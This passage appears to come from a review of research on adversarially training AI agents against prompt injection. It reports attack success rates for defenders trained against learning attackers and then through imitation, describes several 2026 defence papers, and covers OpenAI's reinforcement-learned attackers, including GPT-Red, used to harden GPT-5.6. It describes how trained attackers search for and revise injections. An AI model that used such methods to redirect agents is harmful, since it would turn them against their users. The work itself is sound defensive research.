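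After this training, the researchers had stronger language models perform similar tasks while the saved attackers interfered. They then trained the defender to imitate the runs in which the stronger model finished its task safely.

| Defender | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained with a learning attacker, no past versions | 28.1% | 52.9% |
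| Trained with a learning attacker and past versions | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Same, then imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Past versions helped slightly, and imitation helped far more. Trained attackers were still useful in the imitation stage. When the researchers collected the examples under fixed attacks, the final attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 0.25% in the matching run with trained attackers.

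Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished defender and continued training one of the attackers against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is the right kind of test, but the attacker came from the same training run and may have kept searching for the same weaknesses, as the attackers in the Go experiment did.

The imitation stage almost eliminated successful attacks by the trained attackers, but it made little difference to GPT-5.4's success rate. On a separate benchmark with unfamiliar attack goals, attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded 15.8% of the time before the imitation stage and 14.1% afterward, although the defender did complete more tasks safely.

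Other recent work tests defences in more demanding ways. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against its adversarially trained model, compared with 94.0% against the previous best-defended one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each defended model and against the undefended original. Its attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters, so this kind of test can be run without a huge model. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains its attacker and defender together on six kinds of attack, with a defender reward that combines safety and usefulness. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker might be rewarded for making a task impossible instead of finding a safety weakness.

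### Attackers that AI developers train

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The company uses the injections this attacker finds to improve its defences. Fortune (2025) quoted the company in December as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger OpenAI project. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. It can test an attack on the defender and use the result to revise the attack before submitting a final version.

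In early trials with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different strengths. In a trial with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was still learning than when they trained against a fixed one.

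OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. The researchers tested the result in several ways:

- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
- When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.
- On attacks and scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test. They had deliberately reserved some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks for this purpose.

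The second test is harder than replaying old attacks because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues do not report training another attacker against GPT-5.6. In Go, the repaired versions of KataGo also beat the attackers they had practised against, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat them.
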